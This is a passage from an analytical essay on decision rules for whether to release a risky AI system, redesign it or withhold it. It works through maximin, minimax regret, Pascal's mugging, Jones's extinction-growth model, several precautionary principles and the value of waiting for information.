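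Few people are that cautious. Someone with k = 4.5 would value an even chance of winning 100 at only 4.4. Ordinary risk aversion therefore doesn't overturn the case for redesign at a catastrophe probability of 0.0001, though it lowers the break-even probability, by half at k = 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objections that people who follow the rule may make plans they later abandon, and may turn down free information, which would be a problem in anyone responsible for safety tests.

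### Adding a state in which withholding is the disaster

Withholding has had a payoff of 0 in every state so far. But in a fourth possible state, a catastrophe of the same size is coming from another source, and only this system could prevent it. For example, the system might be able to design a vaccine in time for an engineered epidemic. The payoffs in this state are 100 for the unchanged system, 90 for the redesigned one and −200,000 for withholding.

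Under maximin, the developer should now release the system unchanged, because the worst payoff is −199,900, only 10 better than the −199,910 for redesigning it. The worst payoff for withholding it is −200,000. Under minimax regret, the developer should redesign the system, because that option has the smallest maximum regret, at 199,910. The maximum is 199,990 for releasing the system unchanged and 200,100 (in the fourth state) for withholding it.

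Write p for the probability of the third state and q for that of the fourth. The redesigned system has an expected value of 90 − 200,000p, and withholding has an expected value of −200,000q. Redesign is better if

p − q < 0.00045.

Only the difference between the two probabilities matters now, not their size. If both were 1 in 10, releasing the redesigned system would still be better by 90.

| Rule | Three states | With the fourth state |
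|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Redesign | Redesign if p − q is below 0.00045, otherwise withhold |
| Maximin | Withhold | Release as it is |
| Hurwicz | Withhold, unless a is above 0.9995 | Release as it is, at every a |
| Minimax regret | Withhold | Redesign |
| Maxmin expected utility, p from 0.00001 to 0.005 | Withhold | Withhold if q is certainly below 0.00455, otherwise redesign |
| Safety-first limit, p = 0.0001 | Redesign if the limit is at least 0.0001, otherwise withhold | The same, but no option may meet a stricter limit |
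| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p^k | Redesign if k is below 4.5 | Redesign if k(p − q) is below about 0.00045 |

Rules that don't use probabilities are the most fragile, because whoever writes the list of states decides the outcome. Maximin would still lead to release even if the fourth state had a probability of one in a billion. An opponent could then add a fifth state in which releasing either version causes a loss of 300,000, and maximin would lead to withholding again. Maxmin expected utility is less fragile because the developer can answer a far-fetched state by showing that its probability is low.

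Minimax regret also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the four-state table gains an option with a payoff of 300 in the third state, -300,000 in the first and 0 in the others. Nobody would choose this option, but it raises the best payoff in the third state. The regret of redesigning in that state therefore rises to 200,210, and under this rule the developer should now withhold.

Expected value is no more robust if its probabilities come from the list of states. If we treat the original three states as equally likely, the redesigned system has an expected value of about −66,600, so withholding is better. With all four states equally likely, redesign has the higher expected value, by 90.

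### Harsanyi's attack on maximin

The economist John Harsanyi made the classic case against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagined someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious one nearby and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the person must take the tedious job, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi added that anyone who took the principle seriously could never cross a street.

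Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to choose principles of justice for a whole society. Rawls replied that he had never meant it as a general rule or for small everyday choices. He thought it suited unusual situations in which people have little basis for estimating probabilities, the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome, and the other options could lead to intolerable ones. Harsanyi found it strange that a sound principle should stop working when the stakes were small. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later built a precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions.

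Rawls's conditions rule out using maximin in the aeroplane example, because travellers know roughly how often planes crash. They also rule it out in the four-state table, where it fails so badly, because withholding no longer guarantees an acceptable result. But almost any refusal to release a powerful system could lead to disaster in some imaginable future, so the developer has to decide which futures are realistic enough to count. That requires a judgement about likelihood, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

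### States that count in part

Part of the trouble is that a state is either on the list or off it. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, instead give each state a degree of membership in the list, μ, between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, memberships don't have to add up to 1, so someone can raise one without changing the others. The developer then multiplies each regret by its state's membership before looking for the largest.

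Suppose the first two states have full membership. If the third has a membership of 0.5 and the fourth 0.1, the largest weighted regret is about 100,000 for redesigning and 20,000 for withholding, so the developer should withhold. If those memberships are swapped, the developer should redesign. If both are as low as 0.0001, the ordinary benefit of 100 becomes the largest regret of withholding, and the developer should again redesign. A far-fetched state can therefore no longer determine the decision just by being on the list. But the developer has to choose memberships, and Dominitz and Manski consider it an open question whether real decision-makers will find them useful.

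The same weighting doesn't work for maximin. Suppose one option yields 20 in a doubtful state and 5 in a state with full membership, while a second option yields 10 and 8. When the doubtful state's membership is 0.1, the worst weighted payoffs are 2 and 1, so maximin chooses the first option. Raising the membership to 1 makes them 5 and 8, so maximin chooses the second, even though the first option is better in the state that became more credible. Dominitz and Manski illustrate this defect with negative payoffs, for which the reversal can't happen, but the positive payoffs here show it.

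They also allow for a residual "none of the above" state whose payoffs nobody knows. The developer sets lower and upper limits on how much worse the redesigned system might be than withholding if something unforeseen happens. Suppose those limits are 1,000 and 200,000, and the other weights are the running example's probabilities, so that redesign starts 70 ahead. If the residual state's weight is above 0.07, the developer should withhold, because even the lower limit outweighs that advantage. If the weight is below 0.00035, the developer should redesign. Between those values, the method does not settle the choice.

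Dominitz and Manski use this to explain that caution makes sense if we assume surprises will mostly count against the new option. If a system might also avert a catastrophe, the lower limit could be −200,000, and then no weight on the unknown would establish a case for withholding it.

### Planning without a forecast

Planners in defence and flood control have long dealt with uncertain futures by checking how each possible measure performs across many scenarios. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to how governments prepare for AI crises. They compare decision rules on one set of ratings, though they don't consider whether developers should release a system.

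Their scenarios cover loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. Within each class, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios matching every combination. They then rated the measures a government could take in each scenario on necessity, effectiveness and possible harm to others. One rule favoured measures that help without backfiring, another only those that would change the course of the crisis, and a third only those that matter in the worst scenarios.

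Most rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The main exception was the rule that counted only decisive measures. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system did so in 32%. If the agreement held up, a government could act before settling how cautious to be. But the pilot covered only 13 of 65 measures, the research team assigned the ratings, and no measure had more than two raters. Mengesha and colleagues treat the rankings as tentative.

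In the running example, different rules lead a developer to different options, so there is no such agreement. The method's results also still depend on which scenarios are listed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that without probabilities, the choice of scenarios acts as the weighting. They cite 15 American planning scenarios from the 2000s. Twelve concerned terrorism, so the resulting list of needs leaned heavily towards terrorism too.

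### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Using probabilities solves the problem of far-fetched states only if the stakes are limited. If the loss in the running example were 200 trillion instead of 200,000, a catastrophe probability of about 1 in 2 trillion would be enough to rule out release. With the fourth state included, the choice would depend on whether p exceeds q by that amount, and no test or argument could show a difference that small. Weitzman's dismal theorem is an extreme case of the same problem.

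Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "Pascal's mugging" problem in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it in 2009. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe the promise, but however small a nonzero probability you assign to it, the stranger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a willingness to accept such bets fanaticism.

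Some decision rules recommend giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way of avoiding this has other implications that are hard to accept. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life and can swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 10,000 swaps, the person has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die at once.

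Beckstead and Thomas find three ways to respond. A reckless person accepts every swap. A timid person refuses at some point, even though the extra risk is minute and the reward could be as large as anyone likes. The third response is to approve of each swap but still prefer the first ticket to the last, which makes preferences circular. Timidity has an odd counterpart for catastrophes, in which a timid developer would approve a redesign that made a large enough disaster very slightly less likely but ten times worse.

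Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) because he finds the alternatives harder to believe. He argues, for example, that if extra value counts for less as the world's total value grows, then whether a gamble is worth taking today could depend on how well people lived in ancient India, which the gamble can't affect. This is a serious objection to valuing outcomes that way, but it doesn't help a developer estimate a probability of one in a trillion.

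A more practical response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to eighteenth-century writers on the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. The naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below about 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old dies within a day. Under his rule, only outcomes of 13 tosses or fewer count, so the expected winnings are $13.

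Buffon's cutoff equals the third state's probability of 0.0001. A developer who ignored that state would value the redesigned system at 90 and release it. But whether a danger falls below the cutoff depends on how people describe it. If they divided a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000 into a hundred routes, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the developer would ignore all of it. The philosopher Bradley Monton, a modern supporter of ignoring small chances, suggests a cutoff of around 1 in 2 quadrillion, which wouldn't exclude any state in the running example.

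An argument for withholding an AI system can fairly be called Pascal's mugging if it relies on a one-in-a-trillion chance of an astronomical loss, and so can an argument for release that relies on a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving everyone. Opponents of withholding sometimes apply the label to all worry about AI catastrophe, but it does not fit a break-even probability of 1 in 2,200. Airlines spend heavily to prevent accidents that happen once in millions of flights, and people don't consider that fanatical.

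### Jones on growth and extinction

Expected-utility calculations also depend on how much people value becoming richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, followed in 2024.

In his simpler model, using advanced AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), while humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Here g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk of extinction. Expected utility is proportional to

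e^(−δT) u(c₀e^(gT)),

where c₀ is consumption today, u(c) is the utility of consuming c, and extinction has a utility of zero. One more year of use costs a chance δ of losing everything and raises consumption by a fraction g. Society should therefore continue until

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ.

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it at about 6 for the United States today, by dividing a value of $250,000 per year of life by consumption of about $40,000 per person.

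With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so society should stop once v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
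| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all for any of these values of γ. Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up", so the important result is how sharply the answer changes with them.

In his second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, at adoption. Without adoption, growth is 2% a year and the death rate is 1%. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

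| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. At γ = 1.01, that limit is far above what people enjoy today, so infinite consumption is worth much more than rapid growth. At γ = 2 or 3, the limit is close, and even infinite consumption is worth only a little more. At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. An ordinary economic model thus produces fanaticism, which Jones finds unappealing.

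Once γ is 2 or more, longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher consumption does. Extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life, so a lower death rate offsets the risk directly. The effect of giving more weight to future generations, through a lower discount rate, depends on whether AI reduces the death rate. At γ = 2 with infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect the death rate, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

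The model leaves out spending on safety and the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. All its thresholds are far above the running example's 0.00045 because the benefits it considers are a transformed economy and possibly a doubled lifespan for everyone. A developer who wants to use thresholds that high has to show that releasing one particular system would bring such benefits, and that people would not get them from a safer system a few years later.

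## Precautionary principles and the conditions they set

Precautionary principles are rules for guarding against serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Part of their appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease and acted too late to prevent much of the damage. Some versions require only sensible safeguards, which a redesign can supply. Others would keep a system off the market until its developer has shown it is safe.

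### Weak and strong forms

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. The usual example is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a UN conference on the environment adopted in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one bad argument for delay but leaves the choice of measure open. A developer who took the third state seriously could comply by either adding a filter or withholding the system.

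Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody may proceed with an activity until they have shown that it is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts the Rio Declaration with the more demanding statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity and calls for examining every alternative, including no action.

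The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the redesigned system's chance of catastrophe lies between 0.00001 and 0.005. The developer can't show that it is below the break-even probability of 0.00045, and critics can't show that it is above. The developer may then release the system if the critics bear the burden, but must withhold it if the burden is the developer's.

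Defenders of the strong form point out that it would require developers to meet a threshold of evidence, not prove safety with certainty. They add that this burden of proof gives developers a reason to study their systems, since a lack of evidence would no longer favour deployment. But testing for rare catastrophes takes so many trials that even a moderate standard of proof can amount to a ban.

The European Commission's communication on the precautionary principle (2000) asked for measures that are proportionate to the chosen level of protection, consistent with measures in similar cases, based on the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and open to review. It accepted that a total ban would be excessive in some cases and the only possible response in others, but it set no threshold between the two. Similarly, Carter and Peterson find an EU description of the principle as "enabling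 rapid response" to a possible danger too vague to serve as a decision rule.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form is "literally paralyzing" because every course of action, including inaction, carries risks. Banning a drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease, so the principle forbids both approving the drug and banning it.

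The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated in 2003. Under this rule, the developer first removes every option with any chance of an outcome below some limit, and then chooses among the rest. This rule leads to the same problem in the running example. With a limit of −100,000 and the original three states, only withholding is left. Adding the fourth state, in which only this system could prevent a catastrophe, removes withholding too, leaving the developer with no options.

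This objection defeats a precautionary principle that counts every conceivable danger. It is much weaker against one that counts only dangers supported by a certain amount of evidence, because releasing a system may pose such a danger when withholding it does not.

### Peterson's incoherence theorem

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, went further and argued that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions with potentially fatal outcomes. "Fatal" here means worse than some cut-off for disaster. The more general of Peterson's two theorems has four premises:

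1. Precaution. If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other, provided that the two outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
2. The Archimedean condition. If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some non-negligible cut in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
3. Dominance. If one act does at least as well as another in every state of the world, the other is not preferable.
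4. Total order. The person choosing can rank all the acts, and the ranking has no cycles.

Peterson proved that these premises contradict each other. The proof uses only rough comparisons of likelihood, but numbers make the conflict easier to see. Suppose one redesign yields 90 and leaves a 0.0004 probability of catastrophe, while a more restrictive one yields 50 and leaves a 0.0002 probability. Both have an expected value of 10. The Archimedean condition requires that the developer be indifferent to some exchange of this kind, but the first premise requires the developer to prefer the safer redesign, however much benefit it gives up.

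Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepted the proof but rejected its premises. The premises require a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when nobody has one, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to damage the ozone layer. The formal version of the first premise also compares acts only by their most likely fatal outcome. Suppose a team can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. One method kills the team in one state of the world, which has a probability of 10%. The other kills the team in eight states with probabilities of about 3% each, or 24% in total. The premise favours the second method, which no advocate of precaution would choose.

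Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the Archimedean condition, which assumes that enough ordinary benefit can make up for a higher chance of disaster. People who believe in precaution deny this. Peterson (2017) defended the theorem in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by the objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*.

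Boyer-Kassem seems right that the theorem doesn't refute someone who rejects all such exchanges. But that person must accept that no benefit could be large enough to justify releasing the redesigned system, unless 0.0001 counts as negligible. A fixed limit on the chance of disaster has the same consequence. Anyone who finds this absurd has accepted that benefits count, and then has to decide how much weight to give them.

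### Gardiner's core principle

Stephen Gardiner's core precautionary principle (2006) tells people to use maximin, but only in certain situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions, which Gardiner adapted from Rawls:

- Nobody knows the likelihoods of the outcomes, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
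- The other options have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The guaranteed minimum also has to be acceptable. The principle therefore requires withholding the system if all four conditions hold, every feasible redesign leaves a realistic chance of an unacceptable outcome, and withholding does not. A redesign is enough if it makes the catastrophe unrealistic. If the developer can defend the estimate of 0.0001 for the third state, the first condition fails and the principle doesn't apply, so the developer can use expected value and release the redesigned system.

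The second condition is the hardest to judge for AI. A company may be able to do without the profits from a new system, but patients may care a great deal about a drug that the system could help design. Aldred, who defends the principle, takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This reading makes the condition easier to satisfy, but it brings back the dispute over the Archimedean condition.

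Gardiner supported the principle by showing that it fits cases where caution seems obviously right, such as buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation fits people's intuitions better. Even if that is true, the four conditions can still help work out why two people disagree about a release.

### Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle

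Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of enormous losses, and politicians delay when a precaution has immediate costs but distant benefits. The principle also depends on the distinction between risk and uncertainty.

Where probabilities are usable, the principle is close to an expected-value calculation that counts the full loss. It then requires withholding the system if the expected loss exceeds the benefit for every feasible redesign. Sunstein has warned that analysts tend to leave out secondary effects, such as the social and psychological consequences of a catastrophe. If including these effects made the loss in the running example five times larger, at 1 million, the break-even probability would fall to 0.00009.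 The redesigned system would be worth −10, and the developer should withhold it.

When nobody can defend a probability estimate, the worst case can count for more. But Sunstein's objection to the strong form of the principle still applies, so a regulator must also consider the worst case of withholding the system. On a reasonable reading, the principle requires withholding only if the worst case of doing so is much less bad than that of any redesign, and if society can bear the resulting losses. Two regulators could accept this reading and still disagree about a particular system, because the principle doesn't specify how large the difference must be or what losses are bearable.

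### Steel's demands for consistency and efficiency

The philosopher Daniel Steel starts from the weak form of the precautionary principle, that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats, and adds a procedure for turning it into a rule. Under the rule, if an activity threatens a specified harm and the evidence meets a specified standard, people should take a specified precaution. Two conditions limit how people can specify the harm, the standard and the precaution. Consistency means that the same rule must not also recommend against the precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that the rule can consistently recommend.

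To set up the rule, decision-makers choose a safety target and define harm as missing it. They then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that produces a consistent rule. Suppose the target is to avoid any catastrophe with a loss of 200,000, and the standard is a scientifically plausible mechanism. If there is such a mechanism by which the redesigned system could cause the catastrophe, but none by which withholding could, the rule can recommend withholding.

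If experts also find it plausible that only this system could stop an engineered epidemic, the rule prohibits both release and withholding, so it is no longer consistent. The developer then has to raise the standard of evidence, perhaps to a mechanism demonstrated in an experiment. If experiments have demonstrated the danger of release but not the system's ability to stop an epidemic, the rule can support withholding again.

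Steel's version of the precautionary principle includes an efficiency requirement that makes redesign the default. It requires withholding only if every less burdensome precaution, including redesign and restricted release, misses the safety target, and if withholding does not pose an equally well-supported threat. Because every alternative must fail, this version matches the expected-value condition, which also covers every alternative, more closely than the other versions do. Its weak point is the safety target, which someone must choose before Steel's procedure can start, and a stricter target rules out more redesigns.

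Steel also argues from history that slow responses to early warnings have repeatedly caused serious harm, whereas many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved no regulation or mild rules that were easy to reverse. For example, US regulators only required a warning label on products containing saccharin. This history is good evidence for acting early but weaker evidence for withholding, because giving up a technology is a much greater sacrifice than adding a label.

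### Taleb and colleagues on ruin

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam would reserve the principle for ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who has lost everything can't return to the table, and an extinct species can't evolve its way back. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, they measure harm by adding up the destruction, D(t), over the time it lasts:

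harm = ∫ D(t) dt, from the start of the damage until recovery.

In one precautionary argument, harm is infinite if there is never any recovery. Any nonzero probability of it then outweighs any finite benefit, so cost-benefit analysis no longer works. Anyone who accepts a small "one-off" risk of ruin also has the same reason to accept the next one, so the risks accumulate.

If the future is long but finite, a developer can still compare options. Suppose ruin causes a loss of 1,000 a year. The total is 200,000 over 200 years, as in the running example, and 1 billion over a million years. The break-even probability falls from 0.00045 to 0.00000009, or about 1 in 11 million, so the developer would need to be extremely cautious. If the loss were infinite and withholding also carried a risk of ruin, no comparison would be possible, as with Weitzman's theorem.

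Taleb and colleagues try to exclude far-fetched dangers by arguing that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years, so scratching one's nose carries practically no risk of ending life. This argument has the same flaw as the Brookhaven collider analysis, but Ord and colleagues' reply about dropping a pencil supports the same conclusion.

The group sorts risks by whether the harm is local or systemic (able to spread through a whole system) and by whether the tail is thin or fat. Local harm with a fat tail calls for rigorous risk management, and systemic harm with a thin tail calls for calculated risks. The precautionary principle applies only to systemic harm with a fat tail, and it requires avoiding the action or changing it so that it can no longer lead to ruin.

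This is a very demanding standard for a redesign. Reducing the chance of ruin from 0.001 to 0.0001 would not meet it, but a barrier that reliably keeps every failure local would. Taleb and colleagues, like Perrow, distrust protection that adds something to a complex system and prefer to remove the source of the threat.

Their two tests can give different results. A pandemic can be systemic and fat-tailed, yet society may recover from it within a few years. They would apply the principle to such a pandemic, even though it isn't ruin by their own definition.

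### Why nuclear power passes and GMOs fail

On these grounds, Taleb and colleagues would allow nuclear power in small amounts. Its accidents can be terrible, but they fall far short of global scale, and researchers have studied them for decades. The group would apply the precautionary principle only if nuclear power grew enough that its threats were no longer local. Perrow, who wanted to abandon nuclear power, gave more weight to the size of an accident and the availability of alternatives. The group seems too confident in the "known statistical structure" of nuclear risk, given how poorly the industry's safety analyses predicted large losses. But losses can be fat-tailed and still confined to one region, so this error doesn't undermine the group's classification of the risk as local.

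They argue that genetically modified organisms (GMOs) are different because they can spread. Modified crops can cross with wild plants, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. Farmers also grow the same few crops over huge areas. In 2014, modified varieties made up almost 90% of US corn and 94% of soybeans, so a hidden flaw could affect much of the food supply at once.

Defenders of GMOs say that farmers have modified crops by selective breeding for generations. Taleb and colleagues reply that breeding works slowly and locally, so harmful varieties die out before they spread. Other defenders point out that potatoes and tomatoes came to Europe from the Americas without an ecological disaster. Taleb and colleagues reply that those plants had long histories of natural testing, and they compare inferring safety from past success to calling Russian roulette safe after surviving a few rounds.

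The most serious objection is that modified crops could reduce hunger. Golden rice, for example, contains a precursor of vitamin A, which many poor people lack. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and say that better policies and ordinary vitamin supplements could solve the problem. That reply works only if the supplements reach the people who need them. Where they don't, withholding the rice also does harm, as Sunstein's objection implies.

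Showing that a gene can spread also doesn't show that it could ruin the food system. Taleb and colleagues say that biologists have no special authority on this risk, just as nobody would ask a carpenter about the odds at a wooden roulette wheel. Probability theory can show what follows if ruin is possible, but it takes biology to establish whether it is. Their argument doesn't cover every GMO, since a modified microbe that couldn't survive outside a sealed tank would pose only a local risk.

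### Verdicts on two AI systems

One hypothetical AI assistant suggests drug doses to doctors. Each mistake harms one patient, and a doctor can catch it. Trials can measure the error rate, and hospitals can switch the assistant off. Another hypothetical system designs genetic sequences, and its developer plans to publish the weights. Someone could use it to create a contagious pathogen. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy could train it to stop refusing. Nobody can defend an estimate of how likely this catastrophe is, and nobody has a credible argument that withholding the model would cause a comparable one.

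| Version | Dosing assistant | Biological design model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form | Add cost-effective safeguards | Act despite the uncertainty; redesign may be enough |
| Strong form | Withhold until trials show that it is safe | Withhold, perhaps indefinitely |
| Gardiner | Does not apply, because trials supply probabilities | Withhold, if people care relatively little about the benefit |
| Sunstein | Redesign and release, if the benefit exceeds the expected harm | Withhold, if society can bear the cost |
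| Steel | Redesign and release, if this meets the safety target | Restricted release, if this meets the safety target; otherwise withhold |
| Taleb and colleagues | Manage the risk in the ordinary way | Withhold, unless a change makes ruin impossible |

The repaired versions give mostly the same answer for the dosing assistant but different answers on restricted release of the biological model. The developer could keep the weights private and let a few vetted laboratories send requests to the model. Under Steel's version, the developer should do this if it meets the safety target, because it gives up less than withholding does. Under Taleb's, the developer should still withhold the model if theft or misuse could lead to ruin. Under Gardiner's, the answer depends on whether theft or misuse is realistic.

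The verdicts also depend on the circumstances in which people use each system. If every hospital in a country ran the same dosing assistant, a faulty update could harm patients nationwide overnight, though the harm would stop when hospitals switched the assistant off. If an epidemic were already spreading and the biological model offered the best chance of a vaccine, withholding the model would no longer guarantee an acceptable minimum, so Gardiner's version of the principle wouldn't require it.

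### Arguments for and against precaution in AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and argue that, combined with the right to life in human rights law, it gives states a positive duty to regulate. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about the probability and that most experts who warn of extinction don't claim it is likely.

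This argument relies on the weak form. It supports a duty to act, which a state could fulfil by requiring safety tests or licences, so it doesn't establish that any particular system must stay unreleased. Druzin and colleagues also stress that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero", but that is too low a threshold because almost anything carries some risk. The argument is more convincing if it rests on specific, credible ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe.

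Critics of precaution emphasise what people would lose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harris and Holm objected that reversing the burden of proof would halt all progress. For AI, the losses might include new medicines and faster economic growth. In Jones's model, such benefits, especially longer lives, could justify a substantial risk of extinction.

If a system's benefits are as large as those Jones considers, people care a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and Gardiner's second condition fails. Under Steel's version, a developer could still withhold the system if no option with smaller losses met the safety target. Under Taleb's, the benefits would not count at all. But few single releases would bring benefits on that scale. A developer who withholds a medical system for two years also gives up only part of its benefit, although the loss is permanent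 for patients who die in those two years.

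## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Withholding a system for a time gives up some of its benefit, but the developer may learn in the meantime whether the system is dangerous. If release is irreversible, the developer can act on that information only before release, while it is still possible to cancel. Waiting can therefore be the best choice even when releasing at once has a positive expected value.

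### Quasi-option value

The idea that waiting has value when a decision is irreversible comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land now or wait. Because development would destroy the wilderness permanently, preserving it lets people decide later, when they know more about its worth. This adds to the value of preservation even for someone who is risk-neutral. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

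Suppose the developer in the running example is no longer sure of the redesigned system's risk. There is a 95% chance that the probability of catastrophe is 0.0001, as before, and a 5% chance that it is 0.005. The average is 0.000345, which is below the break-even probability of 0.00045. Waiting would reveal which figure is right, but would reduce the system's benefit from 90 to 80.

| Plan | Value if the risk is 0.0001 | Value if the risk is 0.005 | Expected value |
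|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 70 | −910 | 21 |
| Wait, then release regardless | 60 | −920 | 11 |
| Wait, then release only if the risk is 0.0001 | 60 | 0 | 57 |
| Withhold for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer should wait. In the general condition B − pL < V, the value of not deploying today (V) rises from 0 to 57 because it now includes the chance to deploy later.

The quasi-option value is 46, the difference between the value of waiting with the information and the value of waiting without it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this is related to but different from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Here the information is worth only 36, because a developer who expected to learn nothing would release now and get 21 instead of waiting.

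Waiting remains the better plan unless the loss from waiting exceeds about 48, over half of the system's benefit. Even a test that often misses the higher risk can make waiting worthwhile, provided it never raises a false alarm and detects that risk in at least 22% of cases. About 50 simulated service lives would achieve that, far fewer than the 6,660 clean ones needed to show that the risk is below the break-even probability. Fewer are needed here because the developer already believes the system is probably safe and only has to rule out one much worse possibility.

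### When waiting is worth less

If no information arrives, waiting is worth 11 and the developer should release now. A delay therefore needs a plan for research that could change the decision. If the average risk were above the break-even probability and nobody could learn more, the developer should withhold the system permanently.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some facts about an AI system may emerge only when many people use it. The developer can't learn those facts by waiting, but might learn them from a restricted release. Suppose a trial with 1% of the full risk reveals which figure is right. The trial adds an expected loss of only about 0.7, so nearly all the value of waiting remains.

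The trial has to be able to reveal the danger through something milder than a catastrophe, such as near misses. If only a catastrophe could reveal it, about one in 20,000 trials of the more dangerous version would do so, and a clean result would be almost no evidence of safety.

People can also die because of a delay. If a medical system would save many patients in its first year, delaying it could easily lose more than 48 of its 90 units of benefit. Waiting also leaves people exposed to any disaster that only this system could prevent. If such a disaster would cause a loss of 200,000 units, immediate release is better when the chance of the disaster happening during the delay is more than about 1 in 5,600.

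### When the prospect of learning justifies more use now

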